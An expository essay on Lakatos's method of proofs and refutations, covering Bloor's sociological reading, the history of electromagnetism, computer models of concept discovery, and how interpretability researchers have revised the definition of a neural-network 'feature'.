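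Bloor considers two versions of his theory. In the first, we can infer a mathematician's surroundings from how he responds to counterexamples. Poinsot presented counterexamples to Euler's formula early in his career but explained them away in 1858, so something relevant in his surroundings should have changed in between. Bloor's chart places some twenty mathematicians by grid and group, but he estimates their positions from the responses that Lakatos reports, so the positions are predictions and the chart is not evidence for them.

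Some of the mathematicians responded differently to different counterexamples. Jonquières barred solids with cavities and tunnels but adjusted the crested cube and the star polyhedra. The followers of Weierstrass welcomed counterexamples to older theorems, then barred the ones that came out of Cantor's work. Lakatos's classroom is also awkward for a social explanation, as Bloor notices, because the pupils share one social setting yet between them make every response the book describes.

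The second version is about the public style of a whole field, not directly about individuals. If two monster-barrers in different institutions have to put up with each other, the field may learn to accommodate both their results even though neither man has changed his mind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because a monster-barrer in a competitive university would refute the first version but not the second. Bloor has dealt with the awkward cases by retreating to a safer claim.

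John Worrall, who co-edited Lakatos's book, replied to Bloor in 1979. Aberdein quotes Worrall's main example, Poincaré's remark that Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand had the same education and the same influences, "and yet what a difference!" Aberdein answers that their influences differed slightly, since Hermite followed German mathematics closely and Bertrand did not. He adds that in Douglas's later work the four types also describe how individuals accept their culture or react against it. The first answer is fair, but the second makes the theory too hard to refute, because anyone who does not fit his surroundings can now count as reacting against them.

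Worrall also found it "grossly implausible" that a genius like Poincaré was simply reflecting his social circumstances when he responded to polyhedra. This is less convincing because, as Aberdein points out, Poincaré's circumstances included his debates with other scientists, which helped to direct his work. Many people come across good reasons through social events such as arguments with colleagues.

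A more basic difficulty is deciding who belongs to the community. Douglas, in an *Introduction* to a collection of studies using grid and group, concedes that it is hard to say whether philosophers were a more distinctive group than aristocrats. It is not obvious that the people who wrote about Euler's formula formed a group at all. They included a Swiss mathematician and a German mineralogist who apparently did not know of each other's work, and the argument lasted over a century.

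### Electromagnetism

Bloor expected the theory to apply to the natural sciences, and he suggested two examples from the Academy of Sciences in Paris. One was the struggle between Pierre-Simon Laplace's supporters and opponents over whether light consists of particles. The other was Louis Pasteur's victory over Félix Pouchet, whose experiments seemed to show life arising from lifeless matter. Pasteur's side dismissed the experiments as incompetent, which Bloor counted as successful monster-barring.

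Kenneth Caneva took up the idea in *What Should We Do with the Monster?* (1981), a study of electromagnetism. In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted announced that a wire carrying an electric current deflects a compass needle. Physicists were used to forces that push or pull along the line between two bodies, as gravity does. Oersted's needle tended to turn crosswise to the wire, and it turned in opposite directions above and below it, as if the force ran in circles around the wire.

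We can try Lakatos's terms on three physicists who responded to the discovery.

- Jean-Baptiste Biot supposed that the current turns the wire into a temporary magnet, so that the new force was ordinary magnetism after all. This is close to monster-adjustment.
- André-Marie Ampère redescribed the magnet instead. He supposed that it contains small electric currents, and that two pieces of current attract or repel each other along the line between them. He also showed that two parallel wires attract each other when their currents run the same way.
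- Michael Faraday accepted the circular force as a basic fact, and in 1821 he built a device in which a wire carrying a current revolved around a magnet.

The terms fit Biot well but Ampère less well, because Ampère's redescription also led him to a new effect, whereas Rho's redrawing of the star polyhedron only removed an objection. Faraday gave up the expectation that the anomaly violated, which resembles Gamma's surrender, but doing so led him to an experiment.

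The social half of the theory fits this case less well. Biot and Ampère belonged to the same Academy but proposed opposite reductions. Biot was a protégé of Laplace, and Bloor says the fight over Laplace's optics looks like a quarrel in a low-grid, high-group community. By that account Biot should have barred the monster, but he accepted Oersted's effect almost at once and helped to measure it. Barring it would have been difficult, since anyone with a battery and a compass could repeat the experiment, and this is a reason to expect social conditions to matter less in physics than in a dispute over the word "polyhedron". Caneva called his subject the "psychosociology" of knowledge, and differences like the one between Biot and Ampère suggest that a purely social account would not be enough.

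### Causes and merits

Going back to the proof could still be better than dismissing the hollow cube as a monster, even if Bloor is right that competition for university chairs led German mathematicians to do it. Competition may explain why Seidel looked for a hidden assumption, but the proof relied on that assumption whatever his motive, and the theorem is true once we add it.

Bloor's attack on Lakatos's editors illustrates the difference. He suggests that Worrall and Zahar defended rigorous proofs in their notes because they were anxious about what sociologists might do with the book, and he calls their retreat into formal logic another case of monster-barring. He may be right about their motives, but they could still be correct about logic. Bloor's better objection doesn't mention motives. He argues that much of what matters in a proof, such as imagining a polyhedron made of rubber, disappears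 when we translate it into formal steps.

Bloor has since denied that he considers all beliefs equally good. Under his principle of symmetry, sociologists should look for the same kinds of causes behind true beliefs and false ones. Bloor (2014), in *Reply to Christopher Norris*, a defence of his history of theories of aerodynamic lift, complains that critics treat the principle as if it meant "parity of esteem". Understood in his way, symmetry is a sensible rule for historians. A doctor can look for the causes of both good and bad eyesight without thinking the two equally useful. But this reading is hard to reconcile with his 1978 remark that mathematics is the outcome of negotiation and nothing more, because it is then unclear what could make one outcome better than another.

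Lakatos, by contrast, proposed in an essay on the history of science to explain as much of that history as possible by the reasons scientists had, which he called internal history, and to use psychology and sociology only for what was left over. His example of something left over is the disappearance of Mendelian genetics from Soviet biology, where Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, persecuted the Mendelians. Bloor objects to having two kinds of explanation, and Collin's *Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program* (2022) continues the discussion of his objection.

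The division between reasons and social conditions is less clean than Lakatos hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Descartes, who held that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun. He defined motion relative to the surrounding matter, so the Earth, carried along by its fluid, does not move. He wanted to avoid contradicting the Church, which explains a definition that otherwise looks contrived. The Church's power was a social fact, but it was also part of the problem Descartes was trying to solve, and given that problem his answer was clever. Something similar may be true of a mathematician who searches a proof because he needs a discovery to get a professorship, since the proof still determines what he finds.

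### Rational reconstruction

Both accounts depend on Lakatos's history being roughly right. He called the dialogue a rational reconstruction, which presents a development as a series of reasonable responses to a problem. Historians have complained that the real events were different, and the differences are not minor.

In Lakatos's classroom, Delta answers each new counterexample with a new definition within minutes. In the footnotes, Möbius and Jonquières use some of these definitions twenty-five years apart and out of order, and no single person goes through the whole sequence. The class also remembers every objection, whereas mathematicians often left objections unanswered because they had not read them. The picture frame counterexample was in print by 1813, but Aberdein notes that works of 1827 and 1858 overlooked it.

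The other departure concerns Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions. Lakatos came to favour a reading that relies on infinitely close points. Such a reading usually needs infinitely large numbers too, so that we can go infinitely far along the series. Grattan-Guinness (1979), in *Lakatos and the Philosophy of Mathematics and Science*, objects that Cauchy rejected infinitely large numbers in lectures he gave in Turin in 1833. In the same year, seven years after Abel had published an exception to the theorem, Cauchy repeated the theorem and its proof word for word. This repetition fits Lakatos's first account, in which Cauchy did not re-examine his proof in response to exceptions. It is also consistent with Cauchy not regarding Abel's series as an exception.

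Grattan-Guinness was not a neutral critic. Lakatos's department had turned him down as a doctoral student in 1966, and he later wrote to Lakatos denying rumours of having plagiarised him. But anyone can check his account of what Cauchy published. He also points out that Bloor accepted Lakatos's history of the theorem without criticism. Bloor's claim that there was a revolution in the 1840s depends on that history.

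Lakatos believed that a theory of rationality gains support when it makes the history of science look reasonable. This test provides little support if the historian has already rearranged the events to look reasonable. The dialogue therefore cannot show that mathematicians usually improved their definitions by answering counterexamples, or that they did so in the order the class follows.

The footnotes are better evidence than the dialogue because they quote real people making each of the responses, including monster-barring, although Aberdein warns that Lakatos is somewhat loose with the record even there. We can't learn from them how common each response was, because Lakatos chose the quotations to suit his story. Nor can we learn much about why people responded as they did, since a published paper contains only the reasons its author was willing to print. For that we would need letters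 and drafts, or an observer in the room, as Darden was with the geneticists at Rockefeller.

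## Computer models and observations of the method at work

Researchers have since looked for better evidence than Lakatos's footnotes. Some have implemented his method in computer programs to see what concepts it produces, and others have read the records mathematicians leave when they solve problems together online.

### A classroom of programs

Alison Pease built the first systematic computer model of the method for her doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *A Computational Model of Lakatos-style Reasoning* (2007). The model is a classroom whose pupils are software agents. Each pupil runs its own copy of HR, a program by Simon Colton that builds new concepts from old ones and conjectures whatever holds for every object it has stored. Pease gave the pupils different objects, so they arrived at different conjectures. When one pupil proposes a conjecture, the others search their own objects for counterexamples,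 and the pupils then suggest repairs.

Pease had to specify some things that Lakatos left vague, such as when to bar an object as a monster. In Lakatos's dialogue, Delta calls the hollow cube a monster because it threatens his theorem. In the program, a pupil can propose barring an object if it is a counterexample to a large enough share of that pupil's conjectures. This criterion is crude, but it takes account of more than the one conjecture under attack.

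Exception-barring became a search for a concept, as an example from arithmetic shows. Suppose one pupil knows the numbers 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and conjectures that every whole number has an even number of divisors. Another pupil knows 1, 4 and 9, which have one, three and three divisors respectively. There are two ways to repair the conjecture.

- The program can look for a concept that covers the counterexamples and none of the supporting cases. "Square number" fits, and the conjecture becomes that every number that is not a square has an even number of divisors. This is true, because divisors come in pairs, such as 2 and 5 for 10, and only in a square does one of them pair with itself.
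- It can look for a concept that covers only supporting cases, such as "prime number", and restrict the conjecture to that. The result is also true, but it leaves out 6, 8 and 10.

The first repair depends on which objects the pupils have. If the second pupil had only 4 and 9, "number with exactly three divisors" would describe them as well as "square", and 16, which has five, would refute the repaired conjecture. Like Beta in the dialogue, the program would choose a safe domain with no account of why it was safe. Lemma-incorporation avoids this, but it needs a proof written out as a list of lemmas, so that the program can check which of them an object violates.

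In this way, Pease's agents arrived at statements that mathematicians already knew, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number except 2 is the sum of two primes. Colton and Pease also tested a related program on 98 false statements, mostly from a standard collection of problems for theorem provers. They reported that for 81 of these, the program found true versions that they judged meaningful.

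The model is good evidence for Lakatos's claim that discovery has enough of a logic for philosophers to describe it. If the responses were only a matter of temperament, nobody could have written them down as procedures. The model is weak evidence that the method finds valuable concepts, because Pease chose the objects and HR's ways of combining concepts, and people had to pick out the interesting results. It does not show whether mathematicians reason like this. *Applying lakatos-style reasoning to AI problems*, by Pease, Ireland and colleagues, later interpreted Lakatos as describing how people with different styles of reasoning work together, which an observer can check.

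### Mathematicians online

In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) studied online discussions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and in a "mini-polymath". In the mini-polymath, anyone could post short comments on a blog to help solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

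The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three of them in a line. A line through one point turns clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this process continues forever. The task is to show that we can choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely often. Twenty-seven people solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments. Martin and Pease sorted the comments by their main activity.

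| Kind of comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
| Conjectures | 20% |
| Proof | 14% |
| Concepts | 10% |
| Other, such as clarification and friendly remarks | 23% |

More than twice as many comments were about examples as about proof. This fits Lakatos's account, but it would also fit that of Pólya, who advised people to try examples long before Lakatos wrote about counterexamples.

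A misunderstanding about the word "windmill", the problem's name for the turning line, is better evidence. Some participants imagined a sail, which sticks out from the pivot in only one direction, and found a counterexample in an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre. Once a sail reaches a corner, it goes round the three corners for ever and never returns to the centre. A full line that starts at the centre keeps visiting all four points, because its other end also meets points. The same four points are therefore a counterexample if the windmill is a sail and an example if it is a line, as the star polyhedron was for Gamma and Rho. Martin and Pease call this monster-adjustment, and suggest that the name "windmill" caused the mistake. The adjustment was plainly right here because the problem used the word "line", whereas Rho had nothing similar to appeal to.

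In a sample of MathOverflow questions, 36% asked whether, or under what conditions, a statement was true. In 34% of the responses people gave explicit examples as evidence for or against a conjecture, and in 37% of the discussions someone acknowledged an error. Mathematicians seem to work by guessing and correcting, at least when they are not writing for a journal. But Martin and Pease saw people form few new concepts there, because most questions were about extending existing theories, and they saw little serious disagreement.

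Martin and Pease could fit most of the examples into Lakatos's categories "with sufficient ingenuity", which gives some reason to doubt the fit. In one discussion, a mathematician gave a construction that used an odd prime q. Someone asked why q had to be odd, and the mathematician agreed that it didn't. Martin and Pease count this as monster-adjustment, but say that, taken alone, it could also be a kind of exception-barring in which one removes a condition. Exception-barring seems the more natural label, because the best exception-barrers also drop the condition of convexity when they find that a proof never used it.

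If one comment fits two categories, finding the categories in a transcript is a weak test of the theory. Olympiad problems also come with defined terms and a guaranteed solution, so these discussions could not show people deciding what a word like "polyhedron" should mean.

### Homology from tables of numbers

By late 2026 AI systems had solved major open problems and could clearly prove results about polyhedra. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI system could also form the concepts. They say that no AI system had yet produced, on its own, a new concept as clear and significant as homology, so they chose homology itself, which mathematicians already agree is worth having, as their test.

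Homology uses algebra to count the holes in a shape. Suppose we cut a surface into triangles and draw a loop along the edges. On a sphere, every loop is the border of some patch of triangles. On a picture frame, a loop round the hole is not, and neither is a loop round one of the bars. The number of independent loops that border nothing is called b₁, and it is 0 for the sphere and 2 for the frame. There are two companion numbers: b₀ counts the separate pieces, and b₂ counts the closed surfaces that have an inside and an outside. These are the Betti numbers, and Poincaré's great discovery was that

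V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

We can calculate the Betti numbers from two tables, or matrices. The first records which vertices each edge joins, and the second records which edges border each triangle. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent of one another, and its nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. The nullity of the first matrix, n₁, is the number of independent loops. The rank of the second, r₂, is the number of independent loops that border a patch, so b₁ = n₁ − r₂. The example with a tunnel is a solid Ákos Császár found in 1949.

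| Solid | V | E | F | n₁ | r₂ | b₁ | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Császár's solid | 7 | 21 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Poincaré's equation is easy to prove once we have these quantities, though thinking of them was difficult. If r₁ is the rank of the first matrix, then V = b₀ + r₁, E = r₁ + n₁ and F = r₂ + b₂. Substituting these into V − E + F cancels r₁ and leaves b₀ − (n₁ − r₂) + b₂.

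### Two agents and a prover

Aggarwal and colleagues gave their system pairs of matrices for many triangulated surfaces. It could use the ranks, nullities and dimensions of the matrices, along with addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality and the logical words "and", "not" and "implies". It had to assemble V − E + F and the Betti numbers from these parts.

The Conjecturing agent directs a program that searches for formulas to fit the data. Several searches each produce a short formula from part of the data, and a final search joins these formulas into one statement. The Skeptical agent controls which surfaces the searches can use and how much each surface counts. An automatic prover then tries to prove the statement. If it succeeds, the Conjecturing agent receives its largest reward and the Skeptical agent an equal penalty. Otherwise the Conjecturing agent tries again, up to fifty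 times. Over many such rounds, both agents learn which choices earn more reward.

The system resembles the dialogue, in which one pupil conjectures and another produces awkward cases, but it leaves out the Teacher's main idea, finding the guilty lemma. The prover returns only 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the Conjecturing agent never learns which step of a proof failed. The experiment tests a weaker claim, that people who care whether their conjectures are provable will form better concepts.

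### Removing one part at a time

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the claim with an ablation study, running the system with different parts missing. The simplest data consisted of spheres and tori, which are ring-shaped surfaces like that of the picture frame. Each version ran for fifteen rounds after training.

| Version | Statements | Using V − E + F | Using b₁ | 95% range for b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
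| Full system | 410 | 2.47% | 5.67% | 4.50–7.22% |
| No reward for proof | 750 | 2.44% | 3.24% | 2.28–4.26% |
| No Skeptical agent | 389 | 2.39% | 4.63% | 3.07–6.18% |
| Random noise in the proof score | 750 | 1.15% | 1.99% | 1.19–2.93% |
| Formula search with no learning | 750 | 0% | 0% | – |

An undirected search never found either quantity (last row), so the task is not trivial. In the first three rows, neither the reward for proof nor the Skeptical agent made much difference to the rate for V − E + F. The reward for proof did raise the rate for b₁, and the two ranges do not overlap. Aggarwal and colleagues see a parallel with history, in which Euler found V − E + F by looking at examples, while b₁ came out of attempts at proof.

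The effect is smaller than the percentages suggest. The full system made about 23 statements that used b₁, and the version without a reward for proof made about 24. The full system needed fewer attempts because a round ends when the system proves something. The reward therefore made the search more efficient, but the search did not find b₁ more often in total. The case for the Skeptical agent is weaker on this measure, because the ranges overlap. It looks stronger when only proved statements are counted. In the full system, 12.7% of these used V − E + F or b₁, compared with 5.9% without the Skeptical agent and 7.0% without the reward.

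### What the system found

One of the successful statements amounts to the claim that if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0. This is close to the class's theorem about simple polyhedra but weaker than Euler's formula, which gives the total as 2. In these data the total is always 0 or 2, so both versions fit equally well. The system expressed the condition b₁ = 0 by stating that n₁ + 1 equals the number of triangles, which is equivalent only because the designers had supplied b₂ = 1 as a premise. The designers, not the system, recognised the result as a statement about holes.

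A harder test added surfaces made of several separate pieces and supplied only the basic rules connecting rank and nullity. The system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁, which follows from Poincaré's equation and involves all of its terms. Aggarwal and colleagues think this essentially meets a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who had proposed giving a machine Euclid's axioms to see whether it rediscovered V − E + F. That seems too generous, because Harris's machine would have to make its own constructions, whereas this one started with matrices of the kind Poincaré's algebra needs. Choosing to describe a surface by such matrices was a large part of the historical discovery.

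The system used Betti numbers far more often when the data included Klein bottles, closed surfaces with no inside or outside. Klein bottles have b₂ = 0 and b₀ = 1, and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that b₂ is easier to find when it varies independently of b₀. This fits Lakatos's account of how awkward cases help reveal concepts, although here the designers knew which awkward case to add.

### Language models on the same data

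The November 2026 version of the paper also reports tests of large language models. Each model received the data on spheres and tori as rows of eight numbers, and a request for an interesting formula that held for much of the data. Aggarwal and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it identified the algebra of a surface and connected it with homology. With six fairly mild prompts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and three older models never succeeded. With a strong hint about invariants of shape, Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one.

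These models had all read about homology in training, so the test shows whether they recognise a known concept rather than whether they can form a new one. Aggarwal and colleagues also judged them by a different standard from the small system. In one answer to the strong hint, Astra wrote c for V − E + F, noted that c is always 0 or 2, and stated that n₁ = F + 1 − c. Since r₂ = F − 1 throughout these data, b₁ = 2 − c. This is the exact relation between b₁ and c, and it is more precise than the small system's "not 0". Aggarwal and colleagues marked the answer as an unsatisfactory partial success because Astra did not explain the algebra behind it, though the small system had explained nothing either.

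## The meaning of "feature" in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained neural networks, usually describe what they find as features. A feature is roughly a property that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in Arabic, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. In 2022 some of them cited Lakatos as a reason not to settle on one too early, and they and others have since found several cases that do not fit their earlier assumptions.

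### Neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list corresponds roughly to a neuron. We can treat the whole list as a point in space. In the small language model GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word, so the space has 768 dimensions. Each neuron is one axis of this space, but there are many other directions, which change several numbers at once in fixed proportions. Some of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, if we take the list of numbers that stands for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the one for "queen".

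Some neurons respond to a single property, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves. Many others, especially in language models, respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Because of them, we cannot define a feature simply as whatever a neuron responds to.

### Three working definitions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and found something wrong with each.

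| A feature is | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any function of the input | This includes arbitrary mixtures |
| A property of the input that people can understand | This leaves out properties that nobody understands yet |
| A property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron | This is slightly circular |

They object to the first definition because "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them. The same features also turn up in different networks, which we would not expect of arbitrary functions. They object to the second by imagining that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on a chemical structure no chemist has noticed. That structure should count as a feature even though we do not understand it.

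"Toy Models of Superposition" favors the third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify, because good vision models reliably develop neurons for them. A property that we now see only in polysemantic neurons may also qualify, if a larger network would give it a neuron of its own. The definition is hard to test, though, because when a network has no neuron for some property, we can always say the network was not large enough.

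Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this definition in mind but said they were not very attached to it. They thought it was probably important "to not prematurely attach to a definition". In a footnote, they cite Lakatos's book as showing why researchers should stay unsure of their definitions and be ready to revise them as they work.

That is the whole citation. It doesn't mention proofs or counterexamples, or propose following the Teacher's method. Elhage and colleagues did reject the first two definitions by thinking of cases where those definitions failed, much as the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue do, but most people who try to define something do the same.

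### Five features in two dimensions

The paper is mainly about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest example, a tiny network must compress five numbers into two and then recover the original five. Each number stands for a feature, and errors on some features count more toward the total than errors on others. What the network learns depends on how often each feature is absent, meaning its number is zero.

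| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

A simplified calculation shows how the pentagon can work. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that only one is present. We read each feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along its direction. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°, so we get 1 for the feature that is present, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If the network multiplies these readings by 1.45, subtracts 0.45 and replaces negative results with 0, it recovers the original values exactly.

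The method fails if two features that are not neighbours are present together. Each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, while the feature between them gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62. After the same correction, the network outputs 0 for both features that are present and 0.45 for the absent one between them. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things a text could be about. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

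Superposition explains polysemantic neurons, since a network with five features and two neurons must use at least one neuron for several features. Superposition also makes the third definition more attractive. If small networks are noisy versions of larger ones, we can think of a feature as something that would have its own neuron in the larger network.

But the experiment cannot show what the features of a real language model are. Elhage and colleagues had to invent the five features because nobody has an independent list of a real network's features to compare results with. They showed that a network can store features in superposition, but only for features they had defined in advance.

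### Autoencoders of different sizes

Researchers next tried to recover features from superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations using a few active units out of many. Each unit has a direction, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by how active the unit is. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many units at once. Many of the units respond to something recognisable, so researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features.

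Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that we cannot break down further. They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and two for Google's Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768 units.

To test for completeness, they inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new unit must carry information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the unit probably duplicates information the smaller autoencoder already had. Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". When that unit is active, the smaller autoencoder's average error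 is 3.29, compared with 2.70 the rest of the time. The larger autoencoder's error rises only half as much.

Bigger autoencoders may not be enough, because Leask and colleagues also found that the units of large autoencoders can often be combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 units, on the directions of 49,152 units from the first. It represented a unit for Albert Einstein with units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It represented a unit for the Android operating system with units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given only the descriptions of the simpler units picked the right original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

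Coloured shapes illustrate why larger autoencoders learn units for combinations of properties. With three colours and three shapes, six units are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine units can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because training penalises active units, it favours the nine combinations even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

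This is good evidence against the assumption that autoencoders converge on a single list as they grow. It is weaker evidence that Einstein is not a basic unit, because the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions it described. It also doesn't strictly refute the third definition from 2022, which was about large networks, not large autoencoders. But it undermines the main method for finding out what a larger network would dedicate its neurons to.

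Leask and colleagues responded by restricting what researchers should claim. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They also call an autoencoder's units "latents" and keep "feature" for properties of the input, so that a shared word doesn't lead researchers to assume the two are the same.

### The strong feature hypothesis

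There is a lot of evidence that networks represent some properties as directions. Researchers can often find such a direction and change the network's behaviour by adding it to the network's activations. Critics distinguish the claim that some properties are directions from the strong feature hypothesis, which is that we can explain everything a network does in terms of such directions, each with a meaning a person could understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

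In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reasoned in a way that fits the strong hypothesis. Researchers had used an autoencoder to find 13 million features in the company's model Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places and concluded that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features still to find.

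This conclusion follows only if a network needs a separate feature for everything it has learned. It might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a part of town. It might also have learned some things without storing them as features, either singly or in combination. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This fairly described how the rival program played, but the program contained no explicit rule to do so.

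Even when a feature exists, it may not mean anything in isolation. Many computer programs use a variable to count how often they have repeated a step. The variable is essential, but it does not correspond to anything in the program's input, so we cannot understand it without understanding the program. Similarly, if we find a feature for Arabic, we learn where the network represents that a text is in Arabic, but not how it detects this. It might use the alphabet or the grammar.

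These objections are convincing against the strong hypothesis but do not refute the weaker claim. They also explain why researchers can find autoencoders useful for exploring a network without believing that the autoencoder's units are the network's real parts.

### Days of the week in a circle

Both the 2022 paper and the usual way of reading autoencoders assumed that a feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it has a single direction and varies only in strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped autoencoder units with similar directions and examined the shape each group traced. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and also the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they found circles for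 days and months.

They widened the definition accordingly, so that a feature can be a function that maps some of the inputs to points in a space of any number of dimensions. To avoid counting arbitrary combinations, they call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place, and their example of parts that never occur together is breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible. Wherever we put the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possibilities for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. For most points neither coordinate is zero, so the two parts do occur together.

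Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each group fit. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Engels and colleagues admit that this makes irreducibility a matter of degree, and that they don't know why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" to test whether the models use the circles.

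| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle does not show that a model calculates with it. There is better evidence that the other two models do. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day, such as "Monday", to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day.

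Olah replied to this work in the same notes from Anthropic. He said that the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense, which means that a network represents two features together by adding them and a stronger feature by scaling it up. Olah kept the second claim and gave up the first, because most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features but would have to start again if features did not add and scale. He also mentioned that the 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which was never published.

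In Lakatos's terms, Engels and colleagues stretched the concept of a feature. Olah dropped a condition that most of the research had never needed, as the best exception-barrers do with convexity. This is an interpretation, since neither uses Lakatos's categories. But Olah again recommended *Proofs and Refutations*, this time by name, and wrote that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research".

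### Whether the circle is continuous

Olah suggested a test for whether the days of the week form a single two-dimensional feature or a collection of one-dimensional ones. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle is probably continuous, and treating it as one feature is more natural. Engels and colleagues already had some evidence for this from Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

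Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the gaps between the days more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the seven days' average activations and moved the model's activation around it in equal steps. In an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. In a layer close to the output, the change was smoother, but they think the later layers represent the model's prediction more than the day itself.

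They also gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart on the ring, but the time of day never moved a day by more than 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as much. Nearly all the information about the hour, 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours, lay outside the plane of the ring.

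The best evidence comes from changing the activations and watching what the model does. For a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from natural text also left gaps between the days, forming seven clusters across tens of thousands of web page excerpts ending in the name of a day.

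So the model largely fails Olah's test, and the days look more like seven separate states than points on a continuous scale. This does not restore the one-dimensional definition, because seven points evenly spaced round a circle do not split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. They are therefore irreducible by the 2024 definition, which never required continuity. Engels and colleagues had already noticed that there was usually nothing between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues refute the further assumption that every point on a smooth curve drawn through a model's representations means something.

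### Counting the characters in a line

Models seem to represent some quantities along a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already in the line, compare that number with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It has to infer all of this from a sequence of words and pieces of words.

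When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that mostly fits within six dimensions, not a line. The character count can still look like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, because a simple linear formula predicts it from the activations very accurately, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect.

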